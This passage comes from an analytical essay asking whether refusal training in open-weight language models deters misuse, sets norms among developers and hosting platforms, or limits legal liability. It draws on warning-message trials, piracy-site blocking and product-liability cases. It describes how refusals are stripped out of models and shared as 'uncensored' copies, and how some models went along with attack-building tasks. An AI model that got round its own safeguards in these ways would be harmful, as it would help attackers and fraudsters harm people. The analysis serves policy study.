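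These trials are strong evidence that a warning message can turn some people away, because participants were randomly assigned to see one or not and did not know they were being observed. But the researchers could not follow people after they left, so some may have looked for similar material elsewhere. Others may only have been curious and had no image to upload.

Evidence from a working site is less clean but much larger in scale. From early 2021, Pornhub showed UK users a warning when their search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that pointed them to a confidential support service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted 4.4 million warnings. In a year of detailed records, about 2.2 million sessions triggered a warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. In a small group of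 5,637 sessions, users carried on despite the warnings. The share of searches that triggered a warning also fell during the project.

The 82% is easy to overinterpret, because some users would have made only one such search anyway. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warnings began, counted sessions instead of people, and could not tell whether users had moved to other sites. Switching the chatbot off gave them a better test. In July 2022, with the chatbot running, 0.080% of searches triggered a warning, compared with 0.088% in July 2023, when only the warning message was in place for most of the month. The difference is consistent with a small effect from the chatbot, but other things could have changed between the two summers.

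The effort-limit model does not fully explain these results. Passing the warning took one click, which is within almost anyone's limit, yet it stopped about a third of the people who would otherwise have continued. Prichard and colleagues think the warnings made the site seem riskier. A refusal could work the same way, by making someone stop and think about what they have asked for. That effect would not depend on how hard the refusal is to remove.

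However, a refusal from a model on a private machine is less threatening. The trial's warning named a government agency and a crime, and visitors had reason to think that someone could trace them. Nobody is watching people who run a downloaded model at home, and many of them know it. People who plan to misuse a model may also start with a modified copy and never see a refusal. The comparison holds best for someone who makes a harmful request on impulse, in an app or with an unmodified model.

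### Blocking one piracy site or many

Film piracy is the closest comparison to open-weight models in one respect, because the files can be copied freely and stay online whatever the authorities do. In 2012, UK courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They added 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, and users could bypass them.

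*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records to compare heavy and light users of the blocked sites before and after each round of blocking. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. The data for the earlier rounds contained only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise.

Blocking The Pirate Bay cut visits to it by at least 80% but did not produce a lasting rise in legal viewing. Its users went to other piracy sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs), which let them reach the blocked site by appearing to be in another country. The larger rounds of blocking in 2013 and 2014 did raise legal viewing. After the 2014 blocks, affected users increased their visits to paid streaming services by 7% to 12% and visited the piracy sites that were still available less often. The 2013 blocks reduced only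 some kinds of piracy and pushed some users towards VPNs.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the effort of searching and learning. When one site disappeared, most of its users already knew another. When dozens disappeared, they had to find a new site, learn to use it and trust that it would not infect their computers. This is consistent with the formula for the barrier, since closing one route achieves little while another is nearly as easy. However, blocking many sites doesn't guarantee success. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes later research that found similar benefits in Brazil and India, but also that blocking 174 sites in Brazil sent more visitors to unblocked pirate sites.

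If equally capable models without refusals are easy to get, training refusals into one model is like blocking only The Pirate Bay, and the 2012 result suggests that a single developer would add little friction this way. The later rounds of blocking suggest that refusals could add friction if most of the convenient alternatives had them too.

Piracy differs from model misuse in two ways, so the comparison may overstate how well friction works against misuse. People who pirate films keep wanting new ones and have to search repeatedly, whereas a model downloaded once can answer any number of requests. They also had an attractive legal substitute in services such as Netflix. Someone who wants help writing threats has no lawful service to turn to, and must either give up or keep looking.

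### One person's work can lower the barrier for everyone

A barrier in software differs from most other small barriers mainly because one person can remove it for everyone else. A shopper who gets more tablets does not change the pack size for other shoppers, and a man who clicks past a warning leaves it in place for the next visitor. But if one of the 100 most determined people in the invented example strips a model of its refusals and publishes the result, the other 999 no longer need to do that work. Their remaining barrier is C, the effort of finding and running the copy.

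This limits what a developer can gain by making safety training harder to remove. Raising R from half a day to a month does not raise the barrier if people can already get a copy with the training removed in five minutes. The increase helps only if it deters everyone who would have made and shared such a copy, or if their copies are noticeably worse.

C also varies from person to person. Someone who already runs models at home has the hardware and software, so getting around a refusal takes little more than the time to find and download a modified copy, perhaps five minutes. Someone who has only used an app must first learn to run a model, which could take three hours, unless somebody offers the modified copy through an app.

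### Signs that friction is working

If friction limits misuse, misuse should rise when it becomes easier to remove the safety training or get a modified copy, and it should rise most among people with little skill or patience. The increase may come suddenly, when misuse becomes easy enough for many people at once. A fair test would need a comparison group, for the same reason that Morgan and colleagues looked at antidepressants. Models improve and gain users all the time, so misuse could grow after a modified copy appears even if the copy didn't cause the increase.

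If the view is right, some people should also give up when a model refuses them. To show this, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal and count how many give up, reword the request or go to another model. If nearly everyone got equivalent help elsewhere within minutes, that would be strong evidence against the view.

If misuse stayed level as modified copies became easier to get, the result would be harder to interpret. It could mean that refusals never stopped anyone, or that getting a copy was already so easy that the effort deterred almost no one, as when the time needed in the invented example falls from five minutes to two. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only with records from before modified copies were easy to find.

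## The view that it sets norms for developers and hosting platforms

Safety fine-tuning that anyone can remove might still influence people who never try to remove it. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reaffirms a commitment to "raising safety standards across the ecosystem", an aim that depends on what other organisations do. One developer's refusals may achieve little if users can switch to another model, and they become more useful if most other developers train their models to refuse too.

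Refusals could shape the conduct of developers, hosting platforms and users. Developers might come to see safety training, and published tests of it, as part of any responsible release. Hosting platforms might use the original model's refusals as a baseline and label or take down copies that lack them. Users might learn from refusals what other people consider unacceptable.

All three involve a norm, meaning a rule that people keep partly because they expect others to keep it and to object when someone breaks it. Common practice alone doesn't show that a norm exists. Everyone at a bus stop may open an umbrella at once because it has started to rain.

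### How far developers have converged

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B without moderation mechanisms in September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2 with safety-trained chat models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. It includes any model without proper safeguards, whether someone removed them or the developer never added any. Mistral 7B was the most downloaded model in the study, with almost 20 million downloads.

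Mistral 7B is a base model, and Meta also published base models without refusals. Mistral's instruction-following versions are a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues also classed the first and third of these as uncensored, with 12.0 million and 10.5 million downloads respectively. Mistral had therefore still not matched Meta on refusals by the third version, though this doesn't show what it did with later and larger models. Mistral 7B and these two versions had more than 42 million downloads together, so the lack of refusals did not deter many people.

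By 2026, leading open-weight models refused blunt harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added publicly known ways to bypass refusals. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, gave a standard set of harmful requests to Claude and three open-weight models. Claude, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 96% to 99% of them, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused fewer.

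The models' responses differ much more when requests are less blunt. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either. In one of ten attempts, K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network. American open models are not an obvious exception, since gpt-oss did not refuse hacking tasks either.

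Part of the gap in biology may also come from the American providers' filters rather than from better safety training. CAISI tested the American models with those filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it alone.

Models are similarly uneven in refusing requests related to terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorist use of technology. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they gave a warning but still supplied the content. They refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Two of the 27 models were modified copies, which slightly lowered the average refusal rate.

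Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax close behind. Open-weight developers can therefore match closed ones on this measure, at least until someone modifies the model. But refusal rates were high on familiar subjects and much lower on others, which suggests that developers share a set of well-known tests more than a view about what a model should refuse.

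Which developers lag also depends heavily on the test. *Chinese open-weight AI models*, from the security company F5, gives scores from the company's own index of resistance to common tricks and hidden instructions. In July 2026, Qwen3.5 scored 81, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 74 and GLM-5.2 scored 47, against 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 the same month and thought it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it compared. Progress within a model family isn't steady either, as Gemma 3's poor results between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 suggest.

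Fewer developers publish safety test results than train their models to refuse harmful requests. Meta, OpenAI and Google all reported safety tests for their open models. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. Z.ai had the resources for such tests, since it is listed in Hong Kong and was worth about $65 billion in July 2026.

OpenAI argued that anyone releasing weights should test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, as it had with gpt-oss. Google reported no such tests in its safety section for Gemma 4. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that no major open-weight developer has publicly established whether its newest and largest models resist removal of their safety training. There is little sign that gpt-oss has raised standards across the field for this kind of testing, the practice that most distinguished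 it.

### Other reasons for developers to do the same thing

Law could explain some of the convergence. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to keep prohibited content, including some political content, out of the output. The rules apply to the service, so a company could comply by filtering answers on its own servers without changing the weights. DeepSeek seems to have built the censorship into its weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, an article on an earlier CAISI evaluation, reports that the models censored answers even when the testers ran the weights locally. A rule about services in China may therefore have affected models that people download elsewhere.

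If these rules were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse more reliably on subjects the Chinese state polices than on others. The 2025 evaluation fits that pattern. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported both censorship and weak security in DeepSeek's models. But a single set of rules does not easily explain why F5's scores for Chinese models range from 47 to 81. This objection is only moderately strong, because the index measures how well a model resists tricks, not which subjects it refuses. Chinese law also has little to do with why an institute in Abu Dhabi or a company in California trains its models to refuse.

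If commercial demand drives safety fine-tuning instead, developers should protect the customer first. GLM-5.2 largely fits that account. Publicly known attacks never hijacked it through a planted email, calendar entry or document, but it helped with all ten attack-building tasks. Resistance to hijacking protects the business that deploys the model, whereas refusing to build an attack protects strangers. However, buyers don't seem to have been pressing for evidence. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model for coding and published no results even for hijacking, where the model did well.

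A developer can also acquire refusals without deciding to. Many developers train on answers that other companies' models wrote, and some of those answers are refusals. Lin and colleagues identified refusals by looking for 227 stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", which they had collected from work on public training data. One company's refusals evidently circulate in material that others can train on. A developer who picked them up this way might score well on standard tests without having a safety policy.

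These explanations can all be partly true, and refusal rates alone cannot distinguish them from a norm. Copied refusals should share their source's odd wording and its mistakes on harmless questions. Refusals that result from law should weaken in models that a company does not offer to the public where the law applies. Refusals that result from customer demand should be rare in models that nobody sells. If developers are following a norm, they should keep to it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage and no law or customer requires it. They should also publish their reasons, and developers who break the norm should face criticism from their peers and feel some need to answer it.

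Falcon3 is promising evidence of a norm, because it comes from a research institute outside China and did well on a test that few developers could have trained for. It might still have learned its refusals from another company's data, and only its training records could show whether it did. It would also help to know when developers began testing modified versions of their own models. If several had started soon after August 2025, without a new law or a request from a large customer, OpenAI's example would be the most likely cause.

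### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

For platforms, this view depends on whether they treat the loss of refusals as a reason to act. In Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent its core value and promised to settle disputes between users and model owners through discussion, "intervening only when necessary". The current policy dates from April 2025. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, and allows Hugging Face to remove content and suspend accounts. It also requires uploaders to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes that duty under Australian users, so it probably reflects Australian law more than a norm among platforms.

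*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the policy also forbids developing or distributing models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. These rules all concern what a model is for or what it produces, and none of them bans a model simply because it lacks refusals. Lin and colleagues nevertheless say that uploading uncensored models breaches the policy, so even careful readers disagree about whether it allows a general-purpose modified copy.

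Enforcement relies on complaints. Lin and colleagues write that moderators review models when users report them, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* help page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. Users therefore complain in front of the model's owner. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, when the community flags a model as high-risk, the company can make it less visible, ask the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disable access.

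Of the 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found, 1,916 (16.52%) carried the Hugging Face tag "Not For All Audiences". They report that Hugging Face had flagged these models as violating its policy, but the Hugging Face newsletter describes the tag as guidance for visitors, to spare them violent or sexual content they did not ask for. Anyone can propose the tag, the model's owner decides whether to accept it, and visitors can click past the resulting notice. The 16.52% is therefore closer to the share of models whose owners agreed to a content warning than to the share a moderator found in breach of policy.

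The other models in the count make the figure even harder to interpret. Some, like Mistral 7B, are not modified copies, and about three-quarters are compressed versions of models that already lacked safeguards. Nearly 3,500 advertise sexual or other adult role-play, for which a warning about audience is most natural, while a model built for hacking might never get one. The survey also covers only models that are still online, so it misses any that the platform has already taken down. The true rate of enforcement could be higher or lower than 16.52%.

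In November 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that Hugging Face was hosting models for cyberattacks. According to 何's summary of the report, the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels advertised missing safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly promoted for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy by 21 October, and 何 mentions none after Transformer's report.

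The removed model seems to differ from the ones that stayed up in how its uploader described it. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* sets out a similar approach, in which the code-sharing site looks at how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which outside sites it links to. A platform that works this way does not need the original model's refusals as a baseline, so it can act on an advertisement for hacking even if the model never refused anything. However, an uploader who writes a blander description may avoid attention.

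Hugging Face has not enforced even its clearer rules consistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of image models made explicitly for pornographic pictures of female celebrities, which the content policy forbids. In July 2026, the watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site. Seven produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. Harm to an identifiable person is much easier to see in these image tools than in a chat model, so if the platform misses them, it is unlikely to be closely policing chat models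 that lack refusals.

Civitai, another platform that hosts image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban mainly changed where people found the files. Copying them would have achieved little if the two platforms had shared a norm against such models.

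The idea of a baseline still has some merit. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of modified models and their originals. Copies whose makers had set out to remove the safeguards answered 68% to 78% of the requests without refusing, depending on the type of copy, compared with 13% to 21% for the originals. A platform could run a similar test and label any upload that refused far less often than its parent. This test would not work for a copy of Mistral 7B, because the original had no refusals to remove. Safety training by the original developer therefore makes this kind of moderation possible.

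Lin and colleagues consider testing every model impractical for researchers, since Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in mid-2024 and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all on one machine would take more than thirteen years. A platform could divide the work among many machines and start with the most downloaded models, so the workload is not an obvious reason for a large company to do no testing.

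Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models on at least one of five other sites, and they reported their findings to all five. In response, two smaller platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services. OpenCSG's promise matters more because it hosted 2,473 of the models, while WiseModel hosted one, but the study does not report what either company did afterward.

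For now, uploaders use the baseline more visibly than moderators do. The label "uncensored" is a selling point only if people expect the original model to refuse, and though it would help a platform find such models, it also helps the people who want them. Some of those people have good reasons. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom 何 quotes, sees clear risks in giving the models away but accepts that security professionals use them to investigate weaknesses. A platform could preserve that use by restricting access to approved accounts, an option Hugging Face already has.

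### What users learn from a refusal

If a chatbot refuses to help someone write a threatening letter, that person may conclude that threats are wrong, or only that this chatbot won't write them. The trials of online warnings measured what people did when they saw a warning, not what they thought was acceptable.

Inconsistent refusals are also a poor way to teach a norm. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, testers requested the same technical content for different stated reasons. The models complied with 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they claimed to be doing research. A user who tries both versions learns which excuse works. Answers that give the content after a warning teach the norm just as poorly, because they suggest that the warning is a formality. Wrongful refusals also weaken the norm, because they give people good reason to take the next refusal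 less seriously.

Application developers don't seem to regard a missing safeguard as a sign of bad intent. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications on GitHub that ran on uncensored models and judged only 14 to be designed for malicious services. Most of the others were ordinary tools for local use, such as document processors and voice assistants. Their developers may have chosen a model for its size or quality without thinking about refusals, particularly since the uncensored category includes popular models like Mistral 7B.

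The same study also covered 52 commercial and free web services that ran on uncensored models, many of them for sexual role-play. Twenty-five used models commercially in breach of their licences. If nearly half of these operators ignore the written terms of the models they depend on, an unwritten norm implied by other models' refusals is unlikely to restrain them. Lin and colleagues found experienced members of criminal forums teaching newcomers how to use uncensored models. A refusal is more likely to influence someone who has not yet formed a view and does not belong to such a forum.

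Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chat models that refuse certain requests with a reason, refuse them without one, or answer them. Some weeks later, they would ask everyone how acceptable the requested conduct was and give them a chance to do something similar with a tool that never refuses. If the people who had met refusals judged the conduct no more harshly and used the second tool the same way as the others, those people would have learned only which requests the first model would answer.

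## The view that it limits legal liability

Fear of lawsuits may also lead a developer to train a model to refuse requests. When someone uses an open-weight model to injure or defraud another person, the victim may never identify the wrongdoer, but can easily find the company that published the model, which usually has money to pay damages.

On this view, the company can cite its safety fine-tuning as evidence of reasonable care, and responsibility passes to whoever strips out the refusals. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on the blog dri.es, defends the underlying principle that responsibility for harm should fall on those who controlled the choices that led to it. Model developers control training and release, businesses that build products control how the model operates in them, and users control deliberate misuse. Under this principle, the developer is still answerable for the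 decision to release the model.

The view is that developers fine-tune models for safety because they fear liability, and that a court would give them credit for doing so. The first claim could be true even if the second is false, because companies often take precautions that no court would reward.

### What an injured person has to prove

In the United States, most of the relevant law is tort law, the largely judge-made rules about when one person must compensate another for an injury. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the duty to take reasonable care covers the release of open weights, even if the developer has no commercial motive. The duty can also cover carelessly enabling someone else's crime, although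 courts sometimes make exceptions on policy grounds.

Judges sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs, known as the Hand formula after the judge who devised it. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety fine-tuning costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 4%. The training saves an expected $1 million, so a developer that skips it is careless. But if most people who would do the harm use modified copies of the model, the training might lower the chance only to 4.9%. It would then save an expected $100,000, which is less than it costs, and a developer could reasonably skip it.

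The formula also applies to every precaution the developer left out. If filtering dangerous material from the pretraining data costs $2 million and would lower the remaining risk from 4% to 1%, it prevents $3 million in expected harm. A developer that omits the filtering is careless, even if it trained the model to refuse.

An injured person may also be able to sue under product liability law, which applies to companies that sell or distribute products. A product has a design defect if its dangers outweigh its usefulness, even if the factory made it exactly as planned. This test resembles the Hand formula, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained a difference in *Luis Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998). Courts judge negligence by what the company knew or should have known when it acted, but they apply the no-fault design test using what people know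 by the time of the trial. A weakness in a model's refusals that researchers discovered after release could therefore count against the developer.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A Lawfare article that argues for product liability concedes that the traditional distinctions between products and services, and between tangible and intangible things, fit AI poorly. According to Ramakrishnan, a federal court in Florida held in 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot built on a language model was a product. Even if a model is a product, product liability almost certainly does not apply to a developer that gives its weights away with no commercial motive. Whether it applies to a developer that expects a commercial advantage from the release is arguable.

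Causation may be the hardest thing to prove, since a criminal could often have used another model. But Ramakrishnan points out that courts tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Publishing a capable chat model with no safety training might count as strong evidence of carelessness. Refusals could therefore help a developer in court even if they would have stopped very few people.

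### Machines with missing guards

If someone else removed a model's refusals, its developer would want to argue that the product was safe when it left the company. Lawyers call this the substantial-modification defence. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, shaped it in a series of cases about machine guards, starting with *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980).

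In 1965 Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine to Plastic Jewel. A safety gate with a clear window covered the moulds, and the machine would not run while the gate was open. The gate prevented Plastic Jewel from moulding beads onto a continuous cord, as it wanted to do, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In 1971 the moulds closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old operator who had worked there for about three weeks.

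Reed-Prentice knew about the holes because its representatives had visited the factory shortly before the sale and seen identical machines with holes in their gates. In a letter, the company complained about the practice and refused to change its design. An expert testified that either of two changes would have made the bead work safe. Judge Fuchsberg, who dissented, put the cost of one at $200 and the other at $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury had assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice.

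The Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer must supply a product that is safe at the time of sale, but need not design one that is impossible to abuse. If a third party destroys a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The rule covered both negligent design and strict product liability.

Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice's knowledge should have decided the case the other way. He compared the sale to giving a loaded gun to a child, and cited decisions from New Jersey, California and Michigan that treated a buyer's misuse as one factor in deciding what the manufacturer should have foreseen. A developer sued elsewhere cannot assume that the court will follow New York.

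Six years later the court limited the defence in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). A falling roll of paper had paralysed a forklift operator. Someone had taken off the forklift's overhead guard, and the operator argued that the manufacturer should not have fitted a "non-welded, easily removable overhead guard". The Court of Appeals let the claim go to trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. If a jury agreed, removing the guard would be part of the forklift's intended use, and the defence would fail.

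It is unclear how easy removal has to be. The Second Circuit noted that the forklift's guard was apparently bolted on, yet lower courts had refused to apply *Lopez* to other bolted or riveted guards. Removing the guard in one of those cases meant loosening 17 bolts with a wrench in four separate steps, and in another it meant forcing out three heavy rivets.

The third case concerned Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who lost his hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning against running it unguarded. It began putting such warnings on new grinders in 1962, after learning that many buyers removed the guards. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, report that three rivets held the guard on, and that it stayed in place for more than 30 years until the supermarket removed it a few weeks before the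 accident.

The trial court dismissed Liriano's design claim but let a jury decide whether Hobart should have warned him. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the Court of Appeals confirmed that a failure-to-warn claim can proceed even when the modification defence blocks a design claim. A warning costs far less than redesigning a machine so that nobody can bypass its guard. The jury assigned 5% of the companies' responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket, and a second jury found Liriano one-third responsible.

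In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld Hobart's liability. It reasoned that even when a danger is obvious, a warning can tell people about a safer option, in this case a grinder with its guard on. It also let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident. Killoran and Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, objected that Liriano could not read English and that the grinder had already lost another warning label. Their objection is reasonable, but a warning might still have reached Liriano through a supervisor or a co-worker.

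### A safeguard that people can easily remove

Suppose a developer publishes a chat model that refuses to help with fraud. Someone removes the refusals, uses the modified copy to write messages that convincingly pose as a bank's, and steals a pensioner's savings. The developer knew before release that people would make copies without the refusals.

The developer's best argument comes from *Robinson*. Its model refused when it left the company, and the fraudster deliberately destroyed the safety feature. The developer knew in general that some people would do this, but Reed-Prentice won even though it knew which customer was cutting holes in its gates. The law does not require a safety feature that no one can defeat. Ease of removal does not necessarily matter, since cutting a hole in a plastic window is also easy. The rule dates from 1980, and New York courts restated it in 2022.

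The pensioner's best answer is *Lopez*. A developer publishes weights so that people can change them, and may advertise this as an advantage, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Juanita Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*, a New York appeals court said the exception covers products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. A developer that invites every kind of modification would find it harder to argue that removing the refusals was an abuse of the product.

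The developer could reply that it invited people to adapt the model to their work, not to remove its refusals. A forklift's detachable guard obstructs some ordinary uses, such as working under a low ceiling. Some users have a similar reason to remove a model's refusals, for instance because it keeps refusing legitimate security research. If the developer knows this and approves, the case strongly resembles *Lopez*. If it publishes the weights for other reasons and discourages removal, *Robinson* is probably the closer case.

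A claimant could also argue that the refusals were badly designed from the start. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a 16-year-old lost her arm to a post-hole digger after a farmer had removed its plastic shield. The shield had broken repeatedly, and he thought a new one would break too. An engineer had seen the shield touch the ground in field tests, but the manufacturer had not tested whether it could withstand that contact. The Court of Appeals upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, holding that removing a shield does not automatically excuse the companies behind it if the shield was defective when sold.

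*Hoover* is most relevant when refusals fail without anyone trying to remove them. For example, a bank might train an open-weight model on its customer letters and accidentally weaken the refusals. If the developer knew this could happen and never tested for it, the refusals resemble a shield that breaks in normal use. The fraudster's case is different because the refusals worked until he removed them. Judge Smith, who dissented in *Hoover*, would have protected the companies even though the shield broke in normal use, pointing out that the farmer had ignored written warnings and declined to buy a $40 replacement.

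OpenAI's warning that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals helps the company against a business that claims it wasn't told about the risk. The warning does nothing for the pensioner, who has never heard of gpt-oss, and the fraudster already knows what he removed. A warning could matter more to someone who uses an app without knowing that it runs on a modified copy. Like Liriano, that person did not remove the safeguard and may not know that a safer version exists. But the developer cannot put a label on an app it has never seen, and would argue that the app's operator should give the warning.

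The machine cases also differ from the fraud in ways that could help either side. The person who removed the guard did not want anyone to get hurt, and a judge may be more willing to blame a deliberate criminal than a careless employer, which would help the developer. But each of those cases concerned one machine, while someone who modifies a model can publish the result for thousands of others to use, so a court might expect more care from the developer before release. The pensioner could then argue that publishing the weights at all was careless, and that the refusals were never an adequate reason to do so.

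Refusals offer the clearest legal protection when nobody has removed them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a teenager who downloads a model and harms himself after talking to it, because the developer failed to test for such behaviour. In a case like this, a developer could present any safety testing and training it had done as evidence of care, and the argument would be simpler because nobody had modified the model. The legal case for refusals therefore depends heavily on how many people use models as released.

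### What the European Union requires

Tort law usually applies after someone has suffered harm, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes duties in advance. Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these basic duties requires a model to refuse anything. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its weights and basic technical information public is exempt from the first two duties.

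The Act requires much more from providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must test their models, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one possible safety measure. Under the code, safety measures should also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and providers should take into account how they release the model. Refusal training therefore counts as a safety measure even if anyone can remove it, but a provider that relied on it alone for an open-weight model would have a weak case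 that it had met its duties. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, and Meta declined.

The Act does little to hold people responsible for removing a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals can take far less than that. Someone who stays below the threshold can still break other laws, but does not take over the original provider's duties under the Act.

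The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to supporting the liability view. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available to others counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product.

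Refusals could help a developer make that argument, since they show that the released model behaved differently from the modified copy. But the directive also requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product was defective, and its recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. That probably covers a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide, but probably not a fraudster who modifies the model. If a defect in the original model and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the manufacturer generally remains fully liable to the victim.

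The directive may not cover some open-weight developers, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a research model could probably rely on this exemption. It is less clear whether a company could if it gives weights away and earns money by hosting the same model, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. The exemption does not depend on safety training, so a hobbyist who publishes a model with no refusals could qualify even if a company that safety-trains its model does not.

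The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals, mainly death, physical or psychological injury, and loss of property or data. The pensioner who lost money to a fraudster would have to rely on other national law.

### What American statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers open-weight releases.

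Under SB 53, a large developer could list refusals in its framework as a way of reducing catastrophic risk. The statute does not specify how hard they must be to remove, and listing them would not protect the company against a private lawsuit. A false or misleading statement about such risks could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so the law gives a developer more reason to describe its refusals accurately than to strengthen them.

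New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court applying that test to an open-weight model might well have asked whether its safeguards could survive modification. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, and it will now require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Under both laws, developers can describe removable refusals in their safety documents, but neither law makes those refusals a defence.

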